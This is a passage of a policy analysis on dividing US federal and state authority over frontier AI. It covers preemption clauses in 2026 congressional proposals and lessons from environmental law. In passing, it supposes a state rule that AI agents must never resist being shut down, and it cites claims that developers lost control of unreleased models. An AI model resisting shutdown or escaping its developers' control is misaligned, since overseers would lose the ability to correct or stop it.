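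Rubenstein describes three ways federal and state authority might develop. In "AI federalism by default", Congress does little, states fill the gaps and courts settle the conflicts. In "AI federalism by design", Congress sets national standards and either excludes the states from some matters or gives them a role in carrying out a federal program. Rubenstein favors a mixture, "dynamic AI federalism", in which the two levels of government sometimes cooperate, sometimes compete, and revise their rules as the technology changes. Rubenstein argues, without assuming that states will choose well, that the country is safer if no single institution has full control, and that too little friction between governments can be as dangerous as too much.

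A national minimum requires less agreement than a uniform rule. Senators from Texas and California might both accept that developers must report serious incidents, but disagree on whether a company should also face an annual audit. With a national minimum, they can enact the reporting duty and leave audits to each state, whereas a uniform rule would require them to settle both.

The argument has less force where people broadly share an aim. People disagree about whether a hiring tool should correct for racial disparities because their values differ, and different states may reasonably want different answers. But almost everyone wants to stop AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen. They disagree mainly about which precautions work and what burdens they impose, so the better argument for a national minimum in such cases is Buzbee's, that the first federal answer may be wrong.

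### Differing rules above the floor

A national minimum would leave the patchwork of state laws in place, because a company would still have to check every state's law for stricter duties. Alvarez replies that the industry helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have preempted many state laws. That may be a fair criticism of the largest companies, but it doesn't address the burden on startups that had no part in the lobbying. Alvarez concedes that smaller firms' worries about cost may be partly justified.

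Alvarez's better reply is that state AI laws should stay in force until two of them actually conflict, and that Congress should then settle that point. In the 1990s, for example, courts reached contradictory decisions about when an online service was liable for its users' posts, and Congress responded with Section 230, which shields websites from most such claims. Companies would face uncertainty until Congress acted, but Congress would learn which differences cause trouble before removing any of them.

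Critics also object that the strictest state would set the rule for the whole country, as State C did with its 36-month retention period in the earlier example. A federal minimum does not prevent this, but a higher minimum reduces how much the strictest state's rule adds. State C's rule adds 24 months to a federal minimum of 12 months, but only 6 months to a minimum of 30. Companies that dislike the influence of strict states therefore have some reason to accept a high federal minimum.

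### When a ceiling is justified

Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, propose a test for whether federal law should displace stricter state law. The test starts with a strong presumption that states keep their authority. The next step is to identify the federal law's purpose and decide whether it is strong enough to overcome that presumption. Glicksman and Levy look for a purpose that responds to a collective action problem, in which each state follows its own interest and the result is worse for the country. The problem must distort the states' incentives enough to justify taking the decision away from them.

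They consider a floor much easier to justify than a ceiling. A stricter state rule does not normally interfere with a federal rule meant to protect people, and usually serves the same goal. Every protective statute is also designed to limit the burden on business, so that aim alone may not justify a ceiling.

The test gives different results for different frontier AI rules. Free riding and races to the bottom lead states to regulate too little, which justifies a national minimum but not a ban on stricter state rules. A national maximum is justified only if some problem leads states to regulate too much or makes their separate rules unworkable together.

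The first could arise if a state kept a rule's benefits and pushed most of its cost onto other states. That complaint is plausible against a rule that serves a local preference, but weak against SB 53, whose benefits also spread across the country.

The second could arise from conflicting requirements for the product itself. Verchick and Mendelson give the example of airbags, where manufacturers might have to retool their assembly lines for each state's design. They think shared authority works well as long as governments do not impose different designs. The closest equivalent in AI would be state rules on what data a model may train on, and a uniform federal rule there could pass the test. Duties to publish a safety plan or report an accident sooner would not justify a ceiling, because a developer can meet the strictest version without building a second model.

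The White House argues that AI development is inherently interstate, but it identifies no incentive that makes states regulate too strictly, so its argument does not meet the test either.

If Congress lets only federal officials enforce a standard, Glicksman and Levy regard that as a kind of ceiling, even where the state's own rule is no stricter than the federal one. A second enforcer makes violations more likely to be caught and can add to the penalty. If a federal agency would detect 30 percent of violations and a state, working independently, would detect 20 percent, together they would detect 44 percent. A bill described as a floor can therefore still weaken protection if it stops states from enforcing their own laws.

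### The November 2026 proposals

The Great American AI Act, the leading House proposal in June 2026, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including stricter ones, for three years. The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, left states free to regulate use and deployment. According to a document from Trahan's office reported by Roll Call, it would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of a separate California law on watermarking. The document described state laws on frontier AI as "federalized".

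Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin followed on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan as an original cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The July text, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. That threshold is high enough that the federal standards might not cover smaller accidents, and a broad preemption clause could also displace state rules on them.

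Trahan's revisions of November 19 turned the uniform standard into a minimum. States could keep or adopt stricter rules on the subjects the bill covers, so New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline even if the federal one were longer. Trahan released only a section-by-section summary that day, with the legislative text to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

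On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also establish civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," said Jacobs, a California Democrat, in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said states could adopt "stronger protections for their communities". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

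The promises in the two statements differ slightly. A state safeguard can differ from the federal one without being stronger, as with the competing definitions of a safety incident. A clause that preserves only "stronger" laws would put such a safeguard at risk, while one that preserves any additional duty would protect it.

The sponsors published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, Targeted News Service reported, so the wording is open to comment, but the draft is not yet an introduced bill. The current Congress ends in early January, when its unfinished bills lapse, so sponsors who miss that date will have to start again in the next Congress.

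| Proposal | Stricter state frontier rules | Form published |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Displaced for three years where they regulate development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Replaced by uniform national standards | Introduced bill |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November | Kept | Section-by-section summary |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Kept, according to its sponsors | Outline, then discussion draft |

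A floor would also reduce the risk of a regulatory gap while federal rules are being developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress displaced state law when it passed such a framework, developers could spend years under federal duties that nobody knew how to check. Under a floor, stricter state laws would remain in force in the meantime.

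### Who supports a floor

State lawmakers have an interest in keeping their powers. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that they fear the June draft would leave them unable to protect residents from AI's worst effects. Alvarez complains that Congress considered the 2025 moratorium without first calling the state officials who had passed AI laws to testify.

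On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders for "a strong floor" that would let states go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed. The letter argued that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and that companies had not been open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. It also asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, without which a federal floor would preserve state laws but add little to them.

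Some of these groups are more flexible about preemption than the letter suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes narrow, conditional preemption of state law in its plan for a federal framework. Encode AI also signed the letter, but it had earlier responded favorably to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which included uniform standards. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called that bill "very much a step in the right direction" while noting that important issues remained. Such groups may prefer a demanding uniform rule to a weak floor, especially if Congress would otherwise pass nothing, leaving most states with no frontier law.

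## The case for dividing authority by subject

Congress could divide authority over AI by subject instead of choosing one arrangement for all of AI law. It could write the rules on how companies build models and leave states to write the rules on how people and businesses use them. Some supporters of this middle position add that Congress should displace state laws one issue at a time, and only after deciding what federal rule will replace them.

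The split fits an industry in which developers build models for a national market but companies can adapt products state by state. States already regulate many of the places where people use AI, such as hospitals and schools. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote a draft statute with a similar split. In it, he objects to state rules "targeting model design, training, evaluation, or release by developers" and favors preserving state authority over uses.

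### One issue at a time

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025), a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues mainly from history that no legislature can divide authority correctly in advance. When electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, a power plant could serve only customers within a few miles, and cities regulated it. States began to take over in 1907. Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, and it left retail sales to the states. If Congress had tried to divide authority in 1890, it could not have known that there would be an interstate market to regulate.

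The airline law of 1978 was also narrower than it looks, since it left in force state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

Bullock therefore wants the scope of preemption to match the scope of the new federal policy, at a ratio "close to 1:1". Under one-to-one preemption, Congress replaces each state duty it displaces with a federal duty of the same kind. A federal law that protected AI whistleblowers and made frontier developers publish safety information could displace the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects, but not state rules on self-driving cars. Congress could still deregulate a well-defined activity, but only by deciding that nobody should regulate it.

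Ball's proposal does not meet this standard. It would create a federal transparency duty and, in return, displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock still praises it for naming the categories, because this lets legislators see what they are giving up.

Working issue by issue is slow, and Congress passes few laws. Bullock accepts that some bad state laws would take effect in the meantime, and expects them to strengthen the case for preemption. Companies would still have to comply with those laws until Congress preempted them, but the burden is tolerable as long as most state duties on developers consist of paperwork.

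### The June draft's clause

The House discussion draft of June 2026, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is the fullest attempt to write this division into law. It would bar states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

"Development" means what a developer does to a model before deployment. It includes setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding after tests whether it is safe enough to release. The "model" is only the set of numerical weights that training produces, not a chatbot or hiring tool built around them. "Deployment" means making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software.

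The draft leaves three kinds of state law in force:

- laws of general applicability, along with injury suits and other remedies under state common law;
- laws on activities at or after deployment, including the sale and use of products that contain a model;
- laws that support the powers the act itself gives to states, such as the power of state attorneys general to sue over violations of the federal rules.

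The meaning of the first exception may take years to settle. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) reports finding no cases that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI. The whole clause lapses after three years unless Congress renews it.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, separates the three frontier laws that the draft would "federalize" from two other California laws, AB 2013 and SB 942, that it would "preempt" in whole or in part. As Roll Call pointed out, the bill makes no such distinction, and states could enforce none of these laws. Federal duties of the same kind would replace most of the frontier laws, while voluntary standards would replace SB 942's watermarking duty. By Bullock's standard, only the first replacement is a fair trade.

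### How courts might read "specifically regulating"

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is too broad. This conclusion depends on how judges would interpret "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law with a connection to AI models. It is arguably broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which preempts a state law only if that law's text names the forbidden subject.

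Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test, judging a law by what it makes companies do rather than by the subject its text names. The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that could not walk, but a federal statute bars states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that part of its law regulated only sales. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, any state could control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

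The pork producers who lost in *Ross* eleven years later also challenged a California sales ban, but they had no preemption clause to invoke and relied on the Constitution alone. The June draft would give AI developers such a clause, and a state could not get around it by banning the sale of models trained in ways the state disapproved of. On Bullock's reading, the clause would probably displace any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model.

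The precedent is an imperfect match because the meat statute bars all state requirements that differ from the federal ones and does not contain the word "specifically". Bullock concedes that the cases applying a functional test involve broader wording. Judges would probably use the test against disguised training rules, but would have less reason to strike down a law that companies can satisfy in several ways.

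*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply published in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock repeatedly describes the clause as covering "AI development", when the draft covers only the development of AI *models*. A few companies train leading models, while hundreds of thousands of people and firms build products with them. State statutes often call both groups "developers". So even if courts apply a functional test, few state laws would have the effect of regulating model development.

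### Four state laws under the clause

Both sides agree that the clause would displace SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The federal replacement could be stronger, because the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the safety frameworks that developers publish. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

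The replacement would be weaker for whistleblowers, because it protects only employees who report violations of federal law. An employee who reported a serious danger that broke no law would not be protected. Replacing one protection with another of the same kind can therefore still leave people with less protection.

Part of SB 53 might also survive. The draft leaves activities after deployment to the states, and a report about a model stolen after its release concerns such an activity. Trahan's office evidently did not intend this, since it lists the whole law as federalized.

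*A Missing Word* accepts that parts of AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, arguably regulate model development. Trahan's office defends the loss of these rules as relief for startups and open-source developers, which the law also covers. But the transparency report that the federal draft requires of frontier developers has no item on training data, so an illustrator who wants to know what a model was trained on would lose a source of information with no federal replacement.

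Colorado has replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with SB 189, a less demanding law that governs automated decisions about people. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt SB 189. The reply has the better argument, because a bank that uses a credit-scoring tool is deploying AI, and a vendor that builds the tool on a rented model doesn't change the model's weights. The draft might free a vendor that trains its own model from some duties, but most of the law would remain in force.

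Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to disclose certain facts, protect minors and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Bullock says the draft might preempt such laws if companies could comply only by retraining their models. *A Missing Word* answers that operators can comply with filters, age settings and referrals to human help, and that Idaho's law expressly shields model developers from liability for what an outside operator does. The draft therefore probably would not preempt the Idaho law.

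Suppose a state passed a stricter law that banned chatbots from ever encouraging self-harm, and filters caught 99 percent of such replies. If only retraining could prevent the rest, a judge applying the functional test might treat the ban as a rule on development. The law's validity would then depend on how good filters were at the time of the lawsuit.

### Where building and using overlap

Future of Privacy Forum observes that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. The technology doesn't either.

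Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular job, is the most common overlap. Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. Suppose a state requires hospitals to test diagnostic models for accuracy before using them on patients. A hospital that buys a finished model has to comply, because the seller has already deployed it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could argue that the test is part of development and that the state has no authority over it. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would face less oversight than one that used the model unchanged, because the draft's federal safety rules apply only to frontier developers.

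The draft defines "deploy" in two ways, which creates a problem for pre-release testing. The definition for the federal safety duties excludes giving a model to an outsider for assessment, but the definition in the preemption clause does not. Read literally, the clause could mean that a developer deploys a model by giving it to a testing firm, and that states could regulate what happens from then on, months before the public release. The clause also does not specify who must be able to use the model. If a company's own engineers count, internal use is deployment too.

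That question matters for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing code or sending email with little supervision. The clause does not mention agents, whose behavior depends on both the model's training and the software that limits what they can access. A state could safely require human approval before an agent spends a customer's money, because a company can build that check into the software. But a rule that agents must never resist being shut down might require changes to the model.

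Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes too far in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) when it claims that developers can fix a dangerous or biased model only by changing the model itself. Filters and limits on access also prevent some harm. ARI's argument about evidence is more persuasive. If a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the explanation may lie in records of how a developer trained the model. Even if a state could still punish the discrimination, it could lose the power to require the records that would prove it.

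### The FRONTIER Act's shorter list

The sponsors largely dropped the general distinction between development and use when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead names the subjects states may not regulate: developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents. It expressly protects state laws on harm to minors. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the aim as matching preemption to the functions the act takes on, which is close to Bullock's one-to-one principle.

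| State law | June draft | Federal duty of the same kind in the draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Displaced, except perhaps reports of incidents after release | Yes | Displaced, except its whistleblower rules |
| AB 2013 | Displaced at least in part | No | Probably kept |
| SB 189 | Disputed, probably kept for the most part | No | Kept |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Probably kept | No | Kept |

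Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting that it still had flaws. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), who also had concerns about the June draft, welcomed the narrower preemption. Both comments come from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which picked favorable ones for *What They're Saying*. But Bullock had publicly opposed passing the June draft as written, so this change of view is good evidence that preemption was the main obstacle for at least some critics.

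The July bill's coverage is still not one-to-one. It requires a safety framework only from frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, but its preemption clause protects developers of any size. For example, SB 53 requires a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require one from that developer and would stop California from requiring it. The Commerce Department could only raise the bill's thresholds, which would widen the gap.

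The July clause would also leave a gap in time, because it would take effect on enactment while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The June draft had the same problem. AVERI asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. That would place little extra burden on developers, because they already comply with the state laws.

The July bill's bar on "new substantive obligations" also leaves some doubt, because a state could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 are not new. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target, which suggests that "new" means additional to the federal duties, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

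### The three-year sunset

When the sponsors narrowed the clause on state laws in July, they also dropped the June draft's sunset, so the clause has no expiry date. Trahan's office had defended the sunset as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged", which is a sensible argument for a technology that changes this fast. In November 2025, when ChatGPT was not yet three years old, Bullock wrote that even a three-year sunset might be too long and suggested two years.

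A sunset also changes the bargaining over preemption. Companies that favor preemption have no reason to return to Congress if it is permanent, even if the federal duties become obsolete. If it expires, they must offer something to renew it. The June draft would also have ended the audit program and the statutory basis for CAISI after three years, so supporters of oversight would have needed a new law too.

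But a sunset can only bring back laws that already exist. Bullock's greatest concern was that the June draft would stop states from passing new laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. Recent history supports this concern. California passed a transparency law, SB 53, New York followed with a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added independent audits. The June draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word and included its own audits. If Congress had frozen state law after New York acted, Illinois could not have enacted its audit requirement.

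The June draft would have made this worse by barring states from *establishing* as well as enforcing laws on model development. A legislature arguably could not have passed a statute in 2028 to take effect when the clause lapsed, and would have had to wait until then to pass one. Congress could avoid this by letting states pass laws during the three years but not enforce them until the period ends.

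Another risk is that Congress will renew the framework instead of letting it expire. Congress struggles to pass AI laws, but it often extends expiring provisions that an industry has come to depend on. Bullock fears that a framework adequate for 2026 could stay in place indefinitely. A federal floor would reduce that danger more directly than a sunset, because states could respond to new risks without waiting for federal provisions to expire.

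## Evidence from environmental law on whether states improve on a minimum

A federal floor helps against new risks only if some states go above it, and people elsewhere benefit only if the better rules spread. Nobody can yet check whether either happens with AI, because Congress has set no floor and the oldest state law on frontier AI dates from September 2025. Environmental law has a much longer record, since Congress built the modern Clean Air Act around federal minimums in 1970 and researchers have spent decades studying how states responded.

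### Three ways to divide authority over pollution

Section 116 of the Clean Air Act creates a minimum standard for factories, power plants and other stationary sources. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards, and each state writes a plan to meet them. A state may adopt any limit at least as strict as the federal one without asking permission.

Congress treated cars differently because manufacturers sell the same models nationwide. Section 209 lets only California, which regulated exhaust before the federal government did, get a waiver to depart from the federal standard. Section 177 lets other states adopt the California standard, but they must copy it exactly, so carmakers never face more than two sets of rules. EPA has granted California more than 75 waivers, according to Spencer Fane's *Battle Over California's Vehicle Air Emission Waivers Now in U.S. District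 Court*.

The 2016 chemicals law, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, ties preemption to what EPA has done about each substance:

1. States may restrict a chemical that EPA has not examined.
2. Once EPA publishes the scope of a risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical, states generally may not add restrictions on the uses it covers. This pause can last about three years.
3. If EPA finds no unreasonable risk, its finding displaces state restrictions on those uses.
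4. If EPA does find such a risk, states can act again until a final federal rule displaces theirs.

The law leaves older state restrictions in place, and states may still demand that companies provide information federal law does not already require. Congress also exempted from the pause the first ten chemicals EPA reviewed, including trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer. Minnesota banned most industrial uses of trichloroethylene in 2020, more than four years before EPA issued a national ban.

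| Design | Can a state require more? | Who can end that freedom? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 116 (stationary sources) | Yes, without permission | Congress |
| Sections 209 and 177 (new vehicles) | California with a waiver, others by copying California | EPA or Congress |
| 2016 law (chemicals) | Generally, until EPA acts on the chemical | EPA or Congress |

Under the chemicals law, a federal rule on one solvent leaves states free to regulate another, which is close to Bullock's one-to-one preemption. The pause departs from that principle because states lose authority while EPA is still studying the danger and no federal protection exists. The July FRONTIER Act would leave a similar gap.

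### How many states go above the floor

The political scientist Matthew Potoski surveyed state clean air programs for a 2001 article and found that many exceeded federal standards. States did so in response to what their citizens wanted, and economic pressure did not appear to weaken their programs.

*Restrictions on the Stringency of State and Local Air Quality Programs* (2014), a later count by the National Association of Clean Air Agencies, is less encouraging. In it, 43 state agencies, including the District of Columbia's, described their authority to adopt measures stricter than the federal government's and how often they used it. Only 19 said they "sometimes" did, and most of the rest did so infrequently or never.

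Twenty-three state agencies said that they could not exceed federal requirements or could do so only in special circumstances, usually because of a state law or regulation. Six of these agencies sometimes exceeded them, compared with 13 of the 20 unrestricted agencies. The restrictions did not necessarily cause this difference, because states that want little regulation are also more likely to pass such laws.

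These "no more stringent" laws date back to at least 1995, when McElfish's *Minimal Stringency* found them in nearly half the states, mainly in the South and the intermountain West. Counts for water pollution vary with the definition. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) found limits in more than two-thirds of states, but included laws that protect property rights. Pacific Legal Foundation's *State vs. Federal Water Regulation in a Post-Sackett World* (2026) counted 12 states that prohibit stricter rules and 24 that allow them.

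More states are adopting these restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Red States' Sound Science Laws Echo Trump Regulatory Overhaul* (2026) reports that Alabama, Tennessee and Utah have all made it harder for agencies to exceed federal standards. In 2014, the air agencies in Alabama and Tennessee had reported no such restriction. According to the Associated Press, Alabama's bill followed a campaign that persuaded a state commission to consider updating its limits on arsenic, cyanide and 11 other pollutants. The bill's sponsor, Donnie Chesteen, said Alabama needed it to compete with other southeastern states for business.

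State laws that restrict agencies from exceeding federal requirements seem to have real effects. Woods's *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026) compared states by how broad, strict and long-standing their restrictions were, and found significantly lower compliance costs for industry where restrictions were broader and stricter. Barnes, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, found that after the first Trump administration narrowed federal protection of surface water, public water systems that drew on surface water had more health violations, particularly in states that had no protections of their own or barred their agencies from exceeding federal requirements.

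For AI, this means that a federal floor can act as a ceiling in states that bar their own agencies from exceeding federal rules. All but one of the 43 air agencies said they could regulate where no federal program existed, though some found it difficult. One agency, which generally could not exceed federal rules, said that a weak federal rule can be worse than none. A state agency under a similar restriction on AI rules could now require companies to keep logs for 24 months, but it could not do so after Congress set a minimum of 12.

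This danger is smaller for laws like SB 53, because the environmental restrictions mostly bind agencies and still let a legislature pass a stricter statute. But some legislatures may prefer to restrain themselves. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law already makes it harder for the state to restrict the use of computing.

### Whether competition pulls states down

Researchers have tested the race to the bottom most directly by looking at enforcement. Suppose a state inspects 100 plants a year. If the theory is right, the state should cut inspections when rival states average 80 but feel no pressure to add any when they average 120. A state that also adds inspections in the second case is responding to its neighbors but not racing to the bottom.

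Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this lopsided pattern in state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but the reaction was not lopsided. Konisky also found, in a doctoral thesis that added a survey of state regulators, that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.

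*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and, unlike the earlier work, found the lopsided pattern. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The later study deserves more weight on air pollution because it covers a longer period, but it does not overturn the earlier findings on water and hazardous waste.

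Other economists used President Reagan's transfer of environmental responsibilities to the states as a natural experiment. If states were eager to relax their rules, pollution control should have weakened in the 1980s. John List and Shelby Gerking found in 2000 that environmental quality had not declined. In *Assessing the Empirical Impact of Environmental Federalism*, Millimet (2003) found no discernible effect on spending to reduce pollution before the mid-1980s, and that the data after that fit a race to the top.

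Competition between states is clearer in the laws they pass to restrain their own agencies. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, tested what drove the spread of "no more stringent" laws by comparing when states adopted them and how broad the laws were. States mainly copied their immediate neighbors, but they also responded to industry's costs in a wider group of economic rivals. Chesteen's argument for the Alabama bill fits this finding.

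Federal minimums stayed in force throughout all of these periods, so the studies cannot show what states would do without them. They suggest that states may enforce a federal minimum weakly, which matters for AI bills that rely on state attorneys general. Still, letting states administer federal law is not necessarily a mistake. *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies* (Chang, Sigman and Traub, 2007) presents a model in which the option of state enforcement can make stricter regulation feasible.

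### How one California rule became national

California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars show how a state rule can spread, and how long that can take. The legislature ordered the limits in July 2002. The state's Air Resources Board adopted them in September 2004, to take effect with 2009 models, and applied to EPA for a waiver in December 2005. EPA refused in March 2008, a decision Nash uses as the main example of null preemption.

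By the time the Obama administration granted the waiver in mid-2009, thirteen other states and the District of Columbia had already adopted California's limits. Carmakers risked having to sell one fleet in those states and another in the rest of the country. In May 2009 they joined the White House and California in backing a national program, and federal agencies issued the joint standards in April 2010. California agreed to treat compliance with the federal standards as compliance with its own for 2012 to 2016 models, an arrangement known as deemed compliance.

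The national standard came almost eight years after the California statute. The state rule was only one cause, along with a new president and the Supreme Court's ruling that EPA could regulate greenhouse gases. But the carmakers' change of position follows a pattern familiar from other environmental laws. Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* describes a broad consensus that state rules build support for federal legislation, partly because industries that once opposed it come to prefer it to a variety of state requirements.

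Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress* that EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, along with the 2009 scientific finding that supported them. Four months later, EPA sent Congress California's original 2009 waiver for possible cancellation.

### The fight over California's waivers

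The current dispute began in February 2025, when EPA reclassified three California waivers as "rules" and submitted them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress cancel agency rules by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. It also bars an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so a later president could not easily restore the waivers.

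The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both said waivers were not rules under the act. Congress passed the three resolutions anyway in May 2025, and President Trump signed them on June 12. The best-known of the blocked California programs would have raised electric vehicles' share of new car sales from 35 percent in 2026 to 100 percent in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The other two resolutions concerned trucks.

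California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing (Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*), arguing that EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge appeared open to dismissing at least some of their claims (Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*).

EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. This time California obtained a court order before Congress voted. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell told EPA to undo the June reclassification and accused it of asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress*, 2026). The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions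 rules*, 2026).

Howell's ruling may not restore the waivers that Congress canceled in 2025. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* notes that Congress had not yet acted on the four waivers in Howell's case, and that judges may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency decision. In March 2026, the Justice Department also sued California, arguing that federal fuel economy law preempts one of the state's older car programs. A House bill would require four more federal departments to approve each waiver, according to the Office of Rep. James Gallagher's *Republican bill would limit California pollution waivers* (2026).

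Section 116 has held up better. After EPA's retreat on greenhouse gases, states still have broad authority to limit them from power plants and factories, according to Holland & Hart's *EPA's Retreat on GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate*. States don't need a waiver to set these limits, so EPA has none to revoke or relabel. Congress could still amend section 116, but opponents could normally filibuster the change.

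An AI statute that let states exceed the federal rule only with the commerce secretary's approval would have the same weakness as the car waivers. A savings clause modeled on section 116 would protect states better, since they could act without federal approval.

### Why states may experiment too little

Economists have doubted since at least 1980 that states are the laboratories that supporters of state authority often describe. That year, Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians seeking reelection have little reason to try risky policies, because they take the blame if a policy fails, and other states can copy it without the same risk if it works. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy argued similarly in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009) that states as a group will try too few experiments, because each state bears the full cost of its own but receives only part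 of the value.

A two-state example shows the problem. Testing a new policy costs a state $4 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. A successful policy is worth $10 million to each state, and either can copy it for free. A state acting alone expects a benefit of $5 million, or $1 million after paying for the test. But if its neighbor is already testing the policy, it can wait and expect the same $5 million benefit without spending anything.

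If both states experiment, and their chances of success are independent, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. Each state then expects $7.5 million, or $3.5 million after costs. A state that waits while the other experiments expects $5 million, so waiting is its better choice, even though the two states together would gain $7 million from two experiments and only $6 million from one.

Steven Callander and Bård Harstad identify another, less obvious problem in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). In their model, states also choose which policy to try, and they deliberately choose policies that differ too much, because a neighbor that gains little by copying has more reason to run its own experiment. States then learn less from one another than they could.

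Their remedy is for the central government to let states experiment and then impose a common policy based on the results. States compete to have their own version chosen, because the winner does not have to change its rules. In the example, suppose winning is worth an extra $6 million and a coin toss decides the winner if both experiments succeed. A state that experiments alongside its neighbor then has a 37.5 percent chance of winning, which adds $2.25 million to its expected gain. This brings the total to $5.75 million, more than the state would expect to gain by waiting.

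The environmental record supports some of this. Most air agencies rarely or never went beyond federal rules, as the theory of free riding predicts, although business opposition and self-imposed restrictions could explain the same result. California is the kind of state that would be expected to go first, because its size and severe smog let it keep an unusually large share of the benefits. The vehicle rules provide little evidence on whether states choose policies that differ too much, because section 177 prevents this by requiring states that adopt California's standards to copy them exactly.

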